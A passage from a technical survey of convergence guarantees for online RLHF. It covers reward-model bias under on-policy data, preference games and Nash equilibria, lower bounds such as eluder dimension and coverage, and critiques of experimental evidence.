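$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p^\dagger)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^\dagger\,\|\,p_\phi)\big].$$

Here $p^\dagger$ is the true preference probability for a pair and $p_\phi$ is the predicted one. With fixed data, the entropy term is constant, so only the prediction error matters. With on-policy data, changing the reward model can also lower the loss by shifting the policy towards pairs whose labels are easier to predict. In the example above, moving from the true difference to 1.1 raises the prediction error by 0.027 but lowers the entropy by 0.071.

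Their own example has continuous states and a simulated labeller whose reward has a scale of 0.5. At a KL weight of 2, the loss is smallest at a fitted scale of 0.494, and the resulting policy earns about 1.2% less true reward. At a weight of 100, the bias almost disappears. The bias occurs even though two sampled outputs are never identical in this example, so discarding duplicates would not remove it in general. They conclude that minimising this loss is a different goal from recovering the reward or maximising the labeller's return.

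### What the bilevel view gets right

The usual alternating loop works well in the 90% example because, with unlimited data, the fit is 2.197 under any policy that gives both answers some probability. When the reward class contains the true reward, ignoring the dependence between reward and data does not bias the fit.

The argument for the bilevel formulation is stronger when the reward class is misspecified, because the best fit then depends on which answers people compare. Gaur and colleagues argue that current online methods have distribution drift because they don't account for this dependence. The earlier three-answer example, in which only the second answer has any value, shows how bad the drift can get. Let $w$ be the linear reward model's weight, and suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and each round uses only comparisons from the latest policy.

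If $w$ is slightly positive, the policy favours the third answer. Most of the informative comparisons are then between the second and third answers, and people usually choose the second, so the next fit makes $w$ negative. When $w$ is near zero, each round multiplies it by about $-3$. Eventually $w$ alternates between about $1$ and $-1$, and the policy switches between two worthless answers, giving one of them more than 99.99% of the time in each round.

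The bilevel loss is smallest at $w = 0$, where the policy stays at the reference. The bilevel optimum is therefore the best log-linear policy here, but gradient steps reach it only if $w$ starts within about 0.18 of zero. Keeping all earlier comparisons would also reduce the swings, because the two policies' errors cancel in the pooled data.

The bilevel objective gives the training loop a well-defined target and can prevent instability. But its optimum is not necessarily the true reward, even when the reward model can represent that reward.

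### Preferences that no reward explains

Sometimes there is no true reward to recover. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to cyclic preferences can assign high probability to the wrong choice for a pair missing from its data. If people compare only A with B and B with C, and two thirds prefer the first option in each pair, the fitted reward difference for each pair is $\log 2$. The model therefore predicts that 80% would choose A over C, when in fact two thirds choose C. More comparisons of the same two pairs would not correct this prediction.

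*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence of such cycles in human decisions and notes that Bradley-Terry reward models are only about 70% accurate in practice. Low accuracy alone is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because if people split 70 to 30 on every pair, even the true reward could predict only 70% of the labels.

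A model trained to read both answers together and predict which one wins scored 94.8% on a benchmark's reasoning questions, compared with 87.8% for a Bradley-Terry model trained from the same Llama 3 model. The two were within two points of each other in the other categories. This supports comparing answers directly, but the advantage might come from checking one chain of reasoning against another rather than from capturing cycles in people's preferences.

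### Replacing the reward with a game

With no reward to maximise, theorists ask for a policy that does well against every other policy. Let $P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2)$ be the probability that people prefer an answer from $\pi_1$ to one from $\pi_2$. Two copies of the language model play a game with payoff

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

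which the first player tries to raise and the second to lower. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the KL terms make the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other, so there is exactly one equilibrium. Both players use the same policy there, and the payoff is $\tfrac12$. In the three-answer cycle with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. Every single answer loses to another by two to one, but nothing beats the mixture.

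The value gap is then replaced by a policy's shortfall against its strongest opponent,

$$\tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi,\pi').$$

The equilibrium can differ from the RLHF optimum even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, because win probabilities vary less than rewards. In the 90% example with $\beta = 1$, the equilibrium gives the better answer only 60% of the time, compared with 90% under RLHF. Ye and colleagues note that, under Bradley-Terry, using the log-odds of winning as the payoff would turn the game into ordinary reward maximisation, but they chose the win probability mostly for historical reasons.

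### Guarantees for preference games

Finding the equilibrium of a game requires broader data than maximising a reward, because the comparisons must cover the equilibrium policy's answers against those of every possible opponent. Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide such coverage for language models. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the answers of two Gemma models, which suggests that data from one would cover the other very poorly.

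Their online algorithm fits a preference function and plays the equilibrium of the fitted game. As in the method of Xiong and colleagues, an enhancer policy supplies the other answer in each comparison. The theorem assumes that a finite class $\mathcal P$ contains the true preference function and that an oracle can compute equilibria. Some round's policy then has a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

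$$T \text{ rounds of } \frac{18\,T\log(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ comparisons each.}$$

$T$ is about twice the eluder coefficient, which is related to the eluder dimension and measures how often the fitted model can still mispredict results against new opponents. With a coefficient of 10, a million candidate functions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the total is about 15 million comparisons. The formula has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. But a user would have to identify the good round from validation data, and nobody has proved that neural-network training can replace the oracle.

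Simpler methods skip the preference model and update the policy directly. Each update aims for a mirror descent step, which multiplies the current probabilities by an exponential of each answer's win rate and pulls them back towards the reference:

$$\pi_{\text{next}}(y) \propto \pi(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO, a standard method of this kind, can fail for the same reason as on-policy DPO. In their example, with batches of $n$ samples, the gap stays above a constant for all of the first $T$ rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $4n(T+1) \le \delta e^{1/(4\beta)}$. At $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = \tfrac12$, that covers about the first nine billion samples.

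Nan and colleagues' alternative, ENPO, compares answers from earlier policies with answers from an explorer policy chosen to expose poorly covered parts of the game. It also adds a term that favours the learner's own recent answers, whereas XPO's extra term makes the reference policy's answers less likely. They describe their term as a stabiliser, because the explorer policy already handles exploration. ENPO removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ without an equilibrium oracle or a separate preference model, and a variant with additional oracles has regret of order $\log T$.

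ENPO still requires a finite policy class. For every policy in the class that is not already close to equilibrium, the class must also contain the policy that a mirror descent step produces from it. This condition resembles Bellman closure, and a network of fixed size is not guaranteed to satisfy it.

Stronger assumptions about preferences allow faster rates. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* assumes that the win probability is a known function of $\phi_1^\top\Theta\,\phi_2$, where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the two answers' features and $\Theta$ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the answers flips the sign. This model can represent cyclic preferences. In two dimensions, for example, the expression is proportional to the sine of the angle between the feature vectors, so three answers spaced 120 degrees apart each beat the next in a cycle. For the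 equilibrium of the fitted game, the shortfall is at most proportional to the *square* of the error in $\Theta$, and the proof works for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL. The constant of proportionality grows as the penalty weakens.

The penalty moves the equilibrium away from the original game's equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) avoids this with an algorithm that needs no penalty. After an initial phase, the algorithm's shortfall in the original game shrinks exponentially, provided that some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability. The three-answer cycle satisfies this condition, but language generation almost certainly does not, because every answer, including gibberish, would have to win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy.

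### Which theorems bound the true value gap

The theorems for XPO and NN-PG-RLHF bound gaps in value under people's true reward. Both methods fit their models to comparisons already collected, and neither favors a model for making future comparisons easier to predict. The on-policy bias does not arise if the model class contains the true reward or, for XPO, the corresponding optimal policy.

Wu and colleagues note that the performance difference lemma, a standard tool for bounding the gap in value between two policies, does not apply to the SAIL objective. The lemma expresses this gap as an average advantage, but it requires the same reward for both policies, and SAIL defines the reward through the policy. Wu and colleagues' global guarantee therefore concerns only the preference objective.

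| Quantity the theorem bounds | Results | What a bound of zero would mean |
|---|---|---|
| True value gap, no penalty | PG-RLHF, NN-PG-RLHF, SE-POPO | The policy earns the highest attainable true reward |
| Regularised value gap under the true reward | XPO, VPO | The policy makes the best trade-off between true reward and the KL penalty |
| Shortfall against the best opponent | Ye and colleagues; Nan and colleagues; the bilinear analysis | No other policy beats it, after accounting for the penalty |
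| Gap in a preference-prediction objective | Gaur and colleagues (2024); SAIL-RevKL | The policy or reward model is optimal for that objective, which may differ from people's preferences |
| Gradient of a preference-prediction objective | Gaur and colleagues (2025 and 2026) | The reward model is stationary |
| Gradient of the true expected reward | Zhang and Ying | The policy is stationary under the true reward, but may not be the best |

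Of the theorems in the first three rows, only the one for NN-PG-RLHF covers training both a neural reward model and a neural policy with gradient methods, and it requires networks too wide to be practical.

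## Results on what cannot be guaranteed

Better proofs could remove some, but not all, of the assumptions and the data and computation requirements in the earlier theorems. For some tasks, any algorithm needs an impractical number of comparisons or an impractical amount of computation to succeed. Each of these negative results covers a particular class of problems, so it applies to RLHF only if RLHF belongs to that class.

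### A single neuron can hide the best answer

Suppose every answer is a point $y$ on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the true reward is one ReLU neuron,

$$r(y) = 10\,\max(0,\;u\cdot y - 0.9),$$

where $u$ is an unknown unit vector. The reward is 1 at $y = u$ and zero everywhere outside a small cap around $u$. In 20 dimensions the cap covers about one part in 70 million of the sphere. An answer outside the cap earns exactly zero, which rules out a few directions for $u$ and gives no hint about where to look next.

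If $u$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the chance of hitting the cap in $T$ tries is at most $T$ divided by 70 million for any algorithm. A 50% chance of success therefore requires at least 35 million reward queries, or 17.5 million comparisons, since each comparison tests two answers. In 100 dimensions, the cap covers about one part in $10^{37}$.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) prove in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* that the number of samples needed to find the maximum of such a reward grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. For caps of height $\varepsilon$, they state a bound of order $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)}$. Their proof treats the caps as having radius $\varepsilon$, but the radius is about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so the true exponent is about half the stated one and the growth is still exponential.

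This rules out any theorem that guarantees a small value gap for every neural reward using a number of comparisons polynomial in the dimension. It also constrains the neural dueling bandits described earlier. Dong and colleagues point out that a similar algorithm's effective dimension must be exponentially large on these rewards, since otherwise its regret bound would contradict the lower bound.

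Polynomially many samples are enough if the activation is a strictly increasing function of $u\cdot y$, because every answer then gives some information about $u$. Adding a second layer removes this guarantee. For example, the leaky ReLU $\sigma$, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and a small slope $a$ for negative ones, is strictly increasing, but a second layer can compute $\sigma(z)+a\,\sigma(-z)=(1-a^2)\max(0,z)$, which is flat for negative $z$.

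Another option is to seek only a local maximum. Dong and colleagues' ViOlin algorithm finds one when rewards are smooth and noiseless, and the number of samples it needs depends on the complexity of the reward class, not on the dimension of the answer. In the example, however, every point in the flat region counts as a local maximum, so the algorithm can meet this guarantee and still earn zero reward.

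Optimism can slow learning even when the true reward is easy to learn. In another of their constructions, the true reward is linear, but the learner's class also allows for a hidden cap. The linear part is worth at most $\tfrac1{64}$ and a cap could be worth $\tfrac1{32}$, so an optimistic algorithm keeps checking places where a cap might be. Each check rules out only a tiny share of the possibilities, so the algorithm takes exponentially long to settle on the linear reward.

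### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension, which appears in several of the earlier regret bounds, measures how often a learner can be surprised. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, define it through sequences of answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$, each paired with a reward function $f_i$ from the class, such that

$$|f_i(y_i) - f^*(y_i)| > \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(y_j) - f^*(y_j)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 .$$

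Each $f_i$ fits the true reward $f^*$ on all the earlier answers but not on the next one. The eluder dimension at accuracy $\varepsilon$ is essentially the length of the longest such sequence for the worst choice of $f^*$.

For linear rewards in $d$ dimensions with weights of length at most $R$, it is of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$. For a single ReLU neuron, Li and colleagues prove that it is at least

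$$\Big(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

Their proof again uses caps. They set the true reward to zero everywhere and choose many points on the sphere, with none in the cap of height $\varepsilon$ around another. The neuron for each cap equals $\varepsilon$ at its own point and zero at the others, so observing zeros at earlier points does not rule out a reward of $\varepsilon$ at the next. With $R = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about ten million in 20 dimensions and $10^{35}$ in 100.

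The guarantees for KL-UCB and for greedy sampling with general preferences are proportional to the eluder dimension, and the guarantee from Ye and colleagues depends on a related coefficient. Both quantities can be very large for neural rewards, so all three guarantees can be vacuous. Vacuous guarantees alone don't show that the algorithms fail. Exponential dependence on the reward range also looked unavoidable until Mingyu Chen and colleagues found an algorithm without it.

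Even without ReLUs, flatness worsens the bounds. For an increasing function of a linear score, Li and colleagues' upper bound contains the squared ratio of the function's largest slope to its smallest. That factor is about 30 million for the logistic function on scores between $-10$ and 10. *Eluder dimension* (2026) proves a lower bound for a related measure that depends on the ratio of the slope at zero to the slope further out.

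Coverability avoids the problem when the surprises are spread over many prompts. Suppose the points on the sphere are now prompts, each with two answers, one that always earns zero and one that earns the neuron's output. The eluder dimension is still exponential, because a new surprise can occur in each cap. But coverability is at most 2, because choosing between the two answers at random covers every policy. If prompts in the cap are rare, misjudging them has little effect on the average reward, and if they are common, the data will include them.

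When the caps lie among the answers to a single prompt, coverability is also exponential, since different policies can concentrate on different caps. A strong KL penalty still helps, because the penalty for concentrating on the cap can outweigh the reward. In the 20-dimensional example with a uniform reference policy, the reference policy is within a millionth of the best regularised value at $\beta = 0.05$. At $\beta = 0.01$, it falls short by about 0.52, and the search is as hard as before.

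### Computation and the base model

XPO needs few comparisons when coverability is small, but it assumes an oracle that finds the next policy. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) separately count how many answers the algorithm requests rewards for and how many it must sample from a model. Their policies are log-linear, the easiest case in the earlier theory. The algorithm learns an answer's features only when it samples that answer.

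The cost of sampling depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C^* = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

Unlike coverability, which refers to the best possible data source, $C^*$ refers to one particular source, the reference policy. Foster and colleagues prove that, for rewards of bounded size, an algorithm that works on every such problem must either query at least an eighth as many rewards as there are possible answers or draw a number of samples of order

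$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^*\big\}.$$

The hard case has one hidden good answer that the reference policy rarely gives. Another policy in the class gives it often only if its parameter vector points in almost exactly the right direction. The algorithm can either search over directions, which takes time exponential in the number of features $d$, or sample from the reference policy until the answer turns up. With $\beta = 0.05$, 8,000 features and a coverage coefficient of at least 22,000, all three terms are at least 22,000, so the algorithm needs at least on the order of 22,000 samples.

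Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows that good coverage is enough. It first draws many pairs from the reference policy but asks for rewards only when a pair's features differ enough from those it has already seen. It then fits a linear reward, draws further answers from the reference policy, and accepts each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Where the first phase left the estimate too uncertain, the algorithm treats the estimated reward as zero. For a regularised gap of $\varepsilon$ and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the costs are, up to logarithmic factors,

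$$T_{\text{data}} = \frac{R_{\max}^2d^2}{\beta\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}} \quad\text{rewards and}\quad \frac{C^*R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\,T_{\text{data}}^2 \quad\text{samples}.$$

For 100 features, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = \varepsilon = 0.05$ and $C^* = 22{,}000$, that is about four million rewards and $10^{20}$ samples. The number of samples is polynomial in every parameter but far too large to be practical. Using the trained policy also takes a lot of computation, because each answer requires on the order of $C^*$ draws from the reference policy. The algorithm must be given $C^*$, or an upper bound on it, in advance.

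XPO and similar methods use only policies from the chosen class, both to explore and as their final output. Foster and colleagues show that no such method can be data-efficient and also run in polynomial time on every problem, even if the running time may grow polynomially with $C^*$ and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. The oracle in the XPO theorem is therefore a substantial assumption even for log-linear policies. The impossibility result does not apply to SpannerSampling, because its acceptance step produces policies outside the class.

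Exploring token by token can reduce the computation much further. Suppose the reference policy gives each correct token of a 50-token answer with probability one half, and the optimal policy always gives it. The coverage coefficient is then $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, for whole answers but only 2 for single tokens. Foster and colleagues replace the whole-answer coefficient with a quantity like the single-token one, if the optimal policy can also be written as a log-linear choice of each next token. A good base model alone doesn't guarantee this.

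### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Exploration is not the only obstacle. Policy gradient can also stall when the reward model is accurate and the good answers are already common. Since the score function $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy, subtracting the average reward $\bar r$ does not change the gradient of expected reward:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

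The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\theta}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta\|^2}.$$

If the policy's answers all receive nearly the same reward, the gradient of the expected reward is small. This holds for any differentiable policy, including a neural network, as long as the score function is not too large. With a KL penalty, the gradient is also small at the start of training, because the policy then equals the reference policy and the penalty's gradient is zero.

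In the earlier example, a tabular softmax policy gives a good answer worth 1 with probability $e^{-10}$, and every other answer is worth 0. The reward's standard deviation is 0.0067 and the second factor in the bound is 0.0095, so the gradient is at most 0.000064. The bound is exact when there are only two possible answers.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that if a reward model gives the initial policy's answers scores with low variance, both the model's reward and the true reward rise slowly during training. An accurate reward model can still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on whether it ranks answers correctly, not on how far apart it scores them.

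The effect can be large. In one example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a tabular softmax policy initially chooses each with probability 1/3. One reward model scores the answers 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.2, which reverses the last two. With a step size of 0.4 and no KL penalty, the policy needs about 800 steps to reach a true expected reward of 0.8 when trained on the first model, and about 14 when trained on the second.

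Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would fix the problem in this example, and many training pipelines rescale rewards. But with a KL penalty, this changes the optimal policy just as dividing $\beta$ by 50 would. Rescaling also can't help when all the answers the policy currently gives are equally good. The right reward model therefore depends on the policy, as the 2025 paper proves, and the policy keeps changing in online RLHF. Fresh comparisons make the reward model more accurate on current answers but don't necessarily spread out the rewards it gives them.

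When variance is low, a small gradient does not guarantee that the policy is close to optimal. Zhang and Ying, for example, prove convergence to a stationary point of the true expected reward. In the example with $e^{-10}$, however, the untrained policy is already nearly stationary, and its value gap is almost 1.

For tabular policies, the natural policy gradient and updates based on the closed-form optimum avoid this slow progress. Both still require knowing the reward of answers that the policy rarely samples. Supervised fine-tuning that makes good answers more common before RLHF starts would address both problems.

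### Lower bounds for bilevel optimisation

*Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (Ji, 2025) bears on whether any algorithm could improve on the rates in the bilevel papers. It considers problems whose lower level is strongly convex, with a ratio $\kappa$ of largest to smallest curvature. In the worst case, a standard class of methods that use noisy first derivatives needs at least on the order of $\kappa^{5/2}\delta^{-4}$ gradient samples to reach a gradient of length $\delta$.

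The proof constructs a problem in which an algorithm must discover a chain of coordinates to reach the solution. An algorithm that starts at zero can discover each coordinate only after the one before it, and because of noise, only a fraction $p$ of the samples reveal the next coordinate. If the gradient stays large until the algorithm has discovered $N$ coordinates, the algorithm needs about $N/p$ samples to make the gradient small.

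With $\varepsilon = \delta^2$, Ji's lower bound scales as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the same as the 2026 upper bound by Gaur and colleagues. This match does not prove that their rate is optimal, as a newer lower bound shows. Gu, Wu and Yang (2026) prove that reaching a gradient of length $\delta$ takes on the order of $\kappa^8\delta^{-6}$ samples, which scales as $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Their chain has about $\kappa^2\delta^{-2}$ coordinates, and each takes about $\kappa^6\delta^{-4}$ samples to discover. For a gradient of length 0.1, ignoring constants and $\kappa$, the new lower bound is a million samples, while the upper bound of Gaur and colleagues is 10,000.

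The two results are compatible because they allow different kinds of sampling. Gu and colleagues assume a fresh, independent sample for every gradient, while the 2026 algorithm evaluates both its policies on the same trajectories and relies on extra smoothness. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound of $\delta^{-4}$ for problems where the noisy gradients are smooth, although that bound assumes an oracle that is given the approximate location of the lower-level solution. The 2025 algorithm's $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate matches the new exponent, but it isn't optimal for RLHF either, because RLHF allows shared trajectories.

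Lower bounds of this kind apply to methods that must handle every problem in a class, and the hardest of these problems may be nothing like RLHF. In *Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the hard case for a $\delta^{-4}$ bound has the lower-level objective $\mu y^2/2$, whose solution is always zero and does not affect the upper level. All the difficulty therefore comes from ordinary single-level optimisation. In RLHF, an algorithm can also use the closed-form optimum, which a general bilevel problem lacks. The bounds are also on the number of gradient samples, most of which need no human label.

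The simplest lower bound for RLHF comes from a problem with two answers whose true rewards differ by $\delta$, where the algorithm does not know which is better. At $\delta = 0.1$, labellers choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, and a majority vote takes about 650 comparisons to identify it with 90% confidence. Any algorithm needs on the order of $\delta^{-2}$ comparisons to bring the value gap reliably below $\delta$. SE-POPO's upper bound on the number of comparisons has the same exponent, so no algorithm can improve on its dependence on accuracy. Its factors for the number of features and the reward range may still be larger than necessary.

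## What experiments show about convergence

An experiment tests a convergence theorem directly only if the trained system meets the theorem's assumptions and the experiment measures the quantity the theorem bounds. One experiment comes close to meeting both conditions, on a problem small enough to solve almost exactly. The others use larger networks on harder tasks and measure rewards or win rates.

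### A test on a solvable problem

Gaur and colleagues (2026) check their convergence rate on the continuous-state example mentioned earlier, which has a single reward parameter $x$. The state $s$ is a number between $-1$ and 1, the action $a$ is $-1$ or 1, and the learned reward is $\tanh(x)\,as$. The policy network has two hidden layers of eight neurons but only two trainable coordinates. Simulated labellers compare pairs of two-step trajectories using a true reward of $0.5\,as$. Numerical integration gives the exact gradient of $\Phi$, so they can plot the squared gradient averaged over a run, the quantity the theorem bounds.

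A sample complexity of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ means this average should shrink like $N^{-1/2}$ after $N$ interactions. Over ten seeds, the fitted exponent was about $-0.505$. Increasing the budget eightfold should divide the average by 2.83. The measured factor was 2.86, whether the critics started out accurate or badly wrong.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chosen step sizes would produce it almost regardless of the rest of the algorithm. A small gradient step lowers the loss by about the step size $\eta$ times the squared gradient, so over $T$ steps the average squared gradient is about the total drop in loss divided by $\eta T$. Because $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ in the experiment, even gradient descent with exact gradients would give an exponent of $-\tfrac12$. The loss in this problem falls from 0.693 to 0.656, so 2,000 exact steps of size 0.02 would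 give an average squared gradient of about 0.0009.

The plot also cannot show whether the bilevel correction works, because an algorithm that ignored the policy's response would produce almost the same curve. It would converge to $x = 0.549$ instead of 0.541, and the squared gradient at 0.549 is only $1.5\times10^{-6}$, about 600 times smaller than that average. The experiment does show that sampling noise and critic errors were too small to spoil the rate.

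Gaur and colleagues prove that the problem meets their assumptions if the KL weight is large enough, but they don't show that the weight of 2 used in the run is sufficient. A larger weight would make the correction even harder to detect, because the response term at the optimum falls from 0.0012 at a weight of 2 to about $5\times10^{-7}$ at a weight of 100.

A second measurement tests whether the two critics' errors nearly cancel, as the proof requires. In ten runs that started with inaccurate critics, the average squared difference between the errors, after division by the small perturbation, fell from 23.8 to 0.0004, and the main critic's squared error fell from 5.9 to 0.001. These results are evidence that the errors can nearly cancel in practice, at least when the critic's features can represent the true values.

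### Control tasks

The same paper reports results on Walker Walk, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. Each run used 500 synthetic preference labels and about 109,000 interactions. Over five seeds, the new method earned higher average returns than a method adapted from the 2025 paper.

This system is far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. The robot has six continuous controls, while the theorem allows only finitely many actions. The policy and critics are ordinary ReLU networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, and the critics learn their own features. A driving task in the same appendix has only five actions, but it uses similar networks. The plots for both tasks show returns, so they contain no information about the gradient of $\Phi$.

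The comparison also does not test the 2025 theorem, because the adapted method uses a simplified objective from that paper's experiments. Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested the simplified version on a walking task with 100 labels and a door-opening task with 1,000, and it had higher success rates than PEBBLE, an established method for learning from preferences. They leave the full algorithm to future work.

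The full penalty method relies on the difference between the values of two nearly identical policies, divided by $\sigma$. The simplified version drops the second policy and adds the first policy's entire value, divided by $\sigma$, to the reward model's loss. In the two-answer problem with $\sigma = 0.1$, this makes the added gradient 7.3 instead of 0.02. The gradient from fitting the comparisons never exceeds 1, so the added term would dominate it. Gaur and colleagues say that the term encourages a higher optimal value, but adding it to a loss that training minimises has the opposite effect. The runs may show that this objective is useful in practice, but they don't support the convergence theorem.

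Wu and colleagues compare SAIL-RevKL with PEBBLE and plain SAIL on four control tasks. They report Cohen's $d$, the difference in average reward divided by its variation across seeds. It ranges from 0.35 to 0.58 against PEBBLE, and from 0.09 on the standing task to 0.87 on the walking task against SAIL. If each method had five seeds, a difference would need a $d$ of about 1.5 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. These results suggest an improvement but are compatible with chance, and they again measure reward instead of the gap in the regularised objective.

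### Language models

Wu and colleagues also fine-tune three language models and ask GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. In one set of runs they train low-rank adapters, but they say these runs should not count as direct tests of their log-linear assumption. In another they train only the last layer, so each token's score is linear in the trained weights. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses. For the last-layer runs, it shows results for whichever of three regularisation weights gave the most wins.

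| Model | Trained part | SAIL: win / tie / loss | SAIL-RevKL: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Adapters | 1 / 8 / 91 | 3 / 18 / 79 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion | Adapters | 15 / 60 / 25 | 30 / 40 / 30 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Adapters | 23 / 29 / 48 | 34 / 29 / 37 |
| Qwen | Last layer | 1 / 6 / 93 | 4 / 10 / 86 |
| Phi-3 | Last layer | 16 / 44 / 40 | 23 / 34 / 43 |
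| Llama 3 | Last layer | 5 / 26 / 69 | 13 / 28 / 59 |

SAIL-RevKL wins more often in every row, but more wins do not always mean better answers. With Phi-3 adapters, the win rate doubled, but the loss rate also rose from 25% to 30%, and the judge's average score relative to the reference answer fell from $-0.15$ to $-0.30$.

The last-layer runs come closer to the theorem's assumptions but do not meet them all. Their regularisation weights are too small for the corrected proof, and the last layer has redundant directions. The proof also treats a whole answer as one log-linear choice, for which the second derivative of the log-probability is the same for every answer to a prompt. A language model chooses one token at a time, so its second derivative is a sum with one term for the context of each token, and it differs between answers even when only the last layer is trained.

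For DPO, experiments favour fresh data. Kim and colleagues cite eight earlier studies in which on-policy methods outperformed offline ones. They report the same in their own experiments on practical alignment tasks, with steady gains from round to round, while some existing methods got worse in later rounds. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports that earlier online algorithms collapsed, which also shows that fresh comparisons alone do not ensure stability.

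Steady gains are consistent with Kim and colleagues' theorem, but many other processes would produce them too. The theorem bounds the distance from the optimal parameters and the KL divergence from $\pi^*$, and an experiment can measure these only if $\pi^*$ is known. It also assumes a log-linear policy and an exact solution in every round.

One of their practical methods can even have a different endpoint. This method, called reward distillation, fits the policy's implied reward differences to a reward model's scores. In one version, each round uses the latest policy as its reference and subtracts a multiple $\gamma_c$ of $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the scores, where $\pi_k$ is the latest policy. If every round is solved exactly, then

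$$\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \Big(1-\frac{\gamma_c}{\beta}\Big)\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac r\beta$$

up to a constant for each prompt. When $0 < \gamma_c < 2\beta$, this converges to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\gamma_c}$, normalised, so $\gamma_c$ determines the endpoint instead of $\beta$. Kim and colleagues treat $\gamma_c$ as a setting to tune. In the two-answer problem with $\beta = 1$, setting $\gamma_c = 0.5$ would move the better answer's final probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

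Xie and colleagues describe their XPO paper as purely theoretical in focus, although they expect the algorithm to be easy to add to existing training code. The paper's main prediction concerns problems where $\beta$ is small and the reference policy rarely gives the best answers. Benchmark wins over online DPO would not confirm this prediction, because they could come from XPO's use of reference answers instead of its exploration term. A fair test would also run XPO with the exploration term set to zero, and would score all three algorithms by their regularised value under a known reward.

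### Why a rising curve does not show convergence

Reward can rise while the policy moves away from the optimum of its training objective. Suppose online DPO uses the latest policy as its reference in each round, and solves every round of the two-answer problem exactly with $\beta = 1$:

| Rounds | Expected reward | Win rate against the original policy | KL-regularised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
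| 1 | 0.73 | 55% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 59% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 61% | 0.34 |

Reward and win rate improve in every row, but the regularised score, which the theorems for XPO and VPO bound, peaks after one round and ends below its starting value.

A learning curve can also rise and then level off at a bad stationary point. With the cosine policy described earlier, gradient ascent that starts just beyond $\theta = 2\pi/3$ raises the regularised score from 0.34 to 0.40 and stops there, although the best attainable score is 0.62. The learning curve would not show this gap, and repeating the run from the same starting point would give the same result.

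In language-model experiments, the best attainable score is usually unknown. A high win rate shows that the policy beats a particular opponent according to a particular judge, which may be all a developer needs. Estimating the gap to an optimum also requires a known reward and some estimate of the highest attainable score.

### Measuring the assumptions directly

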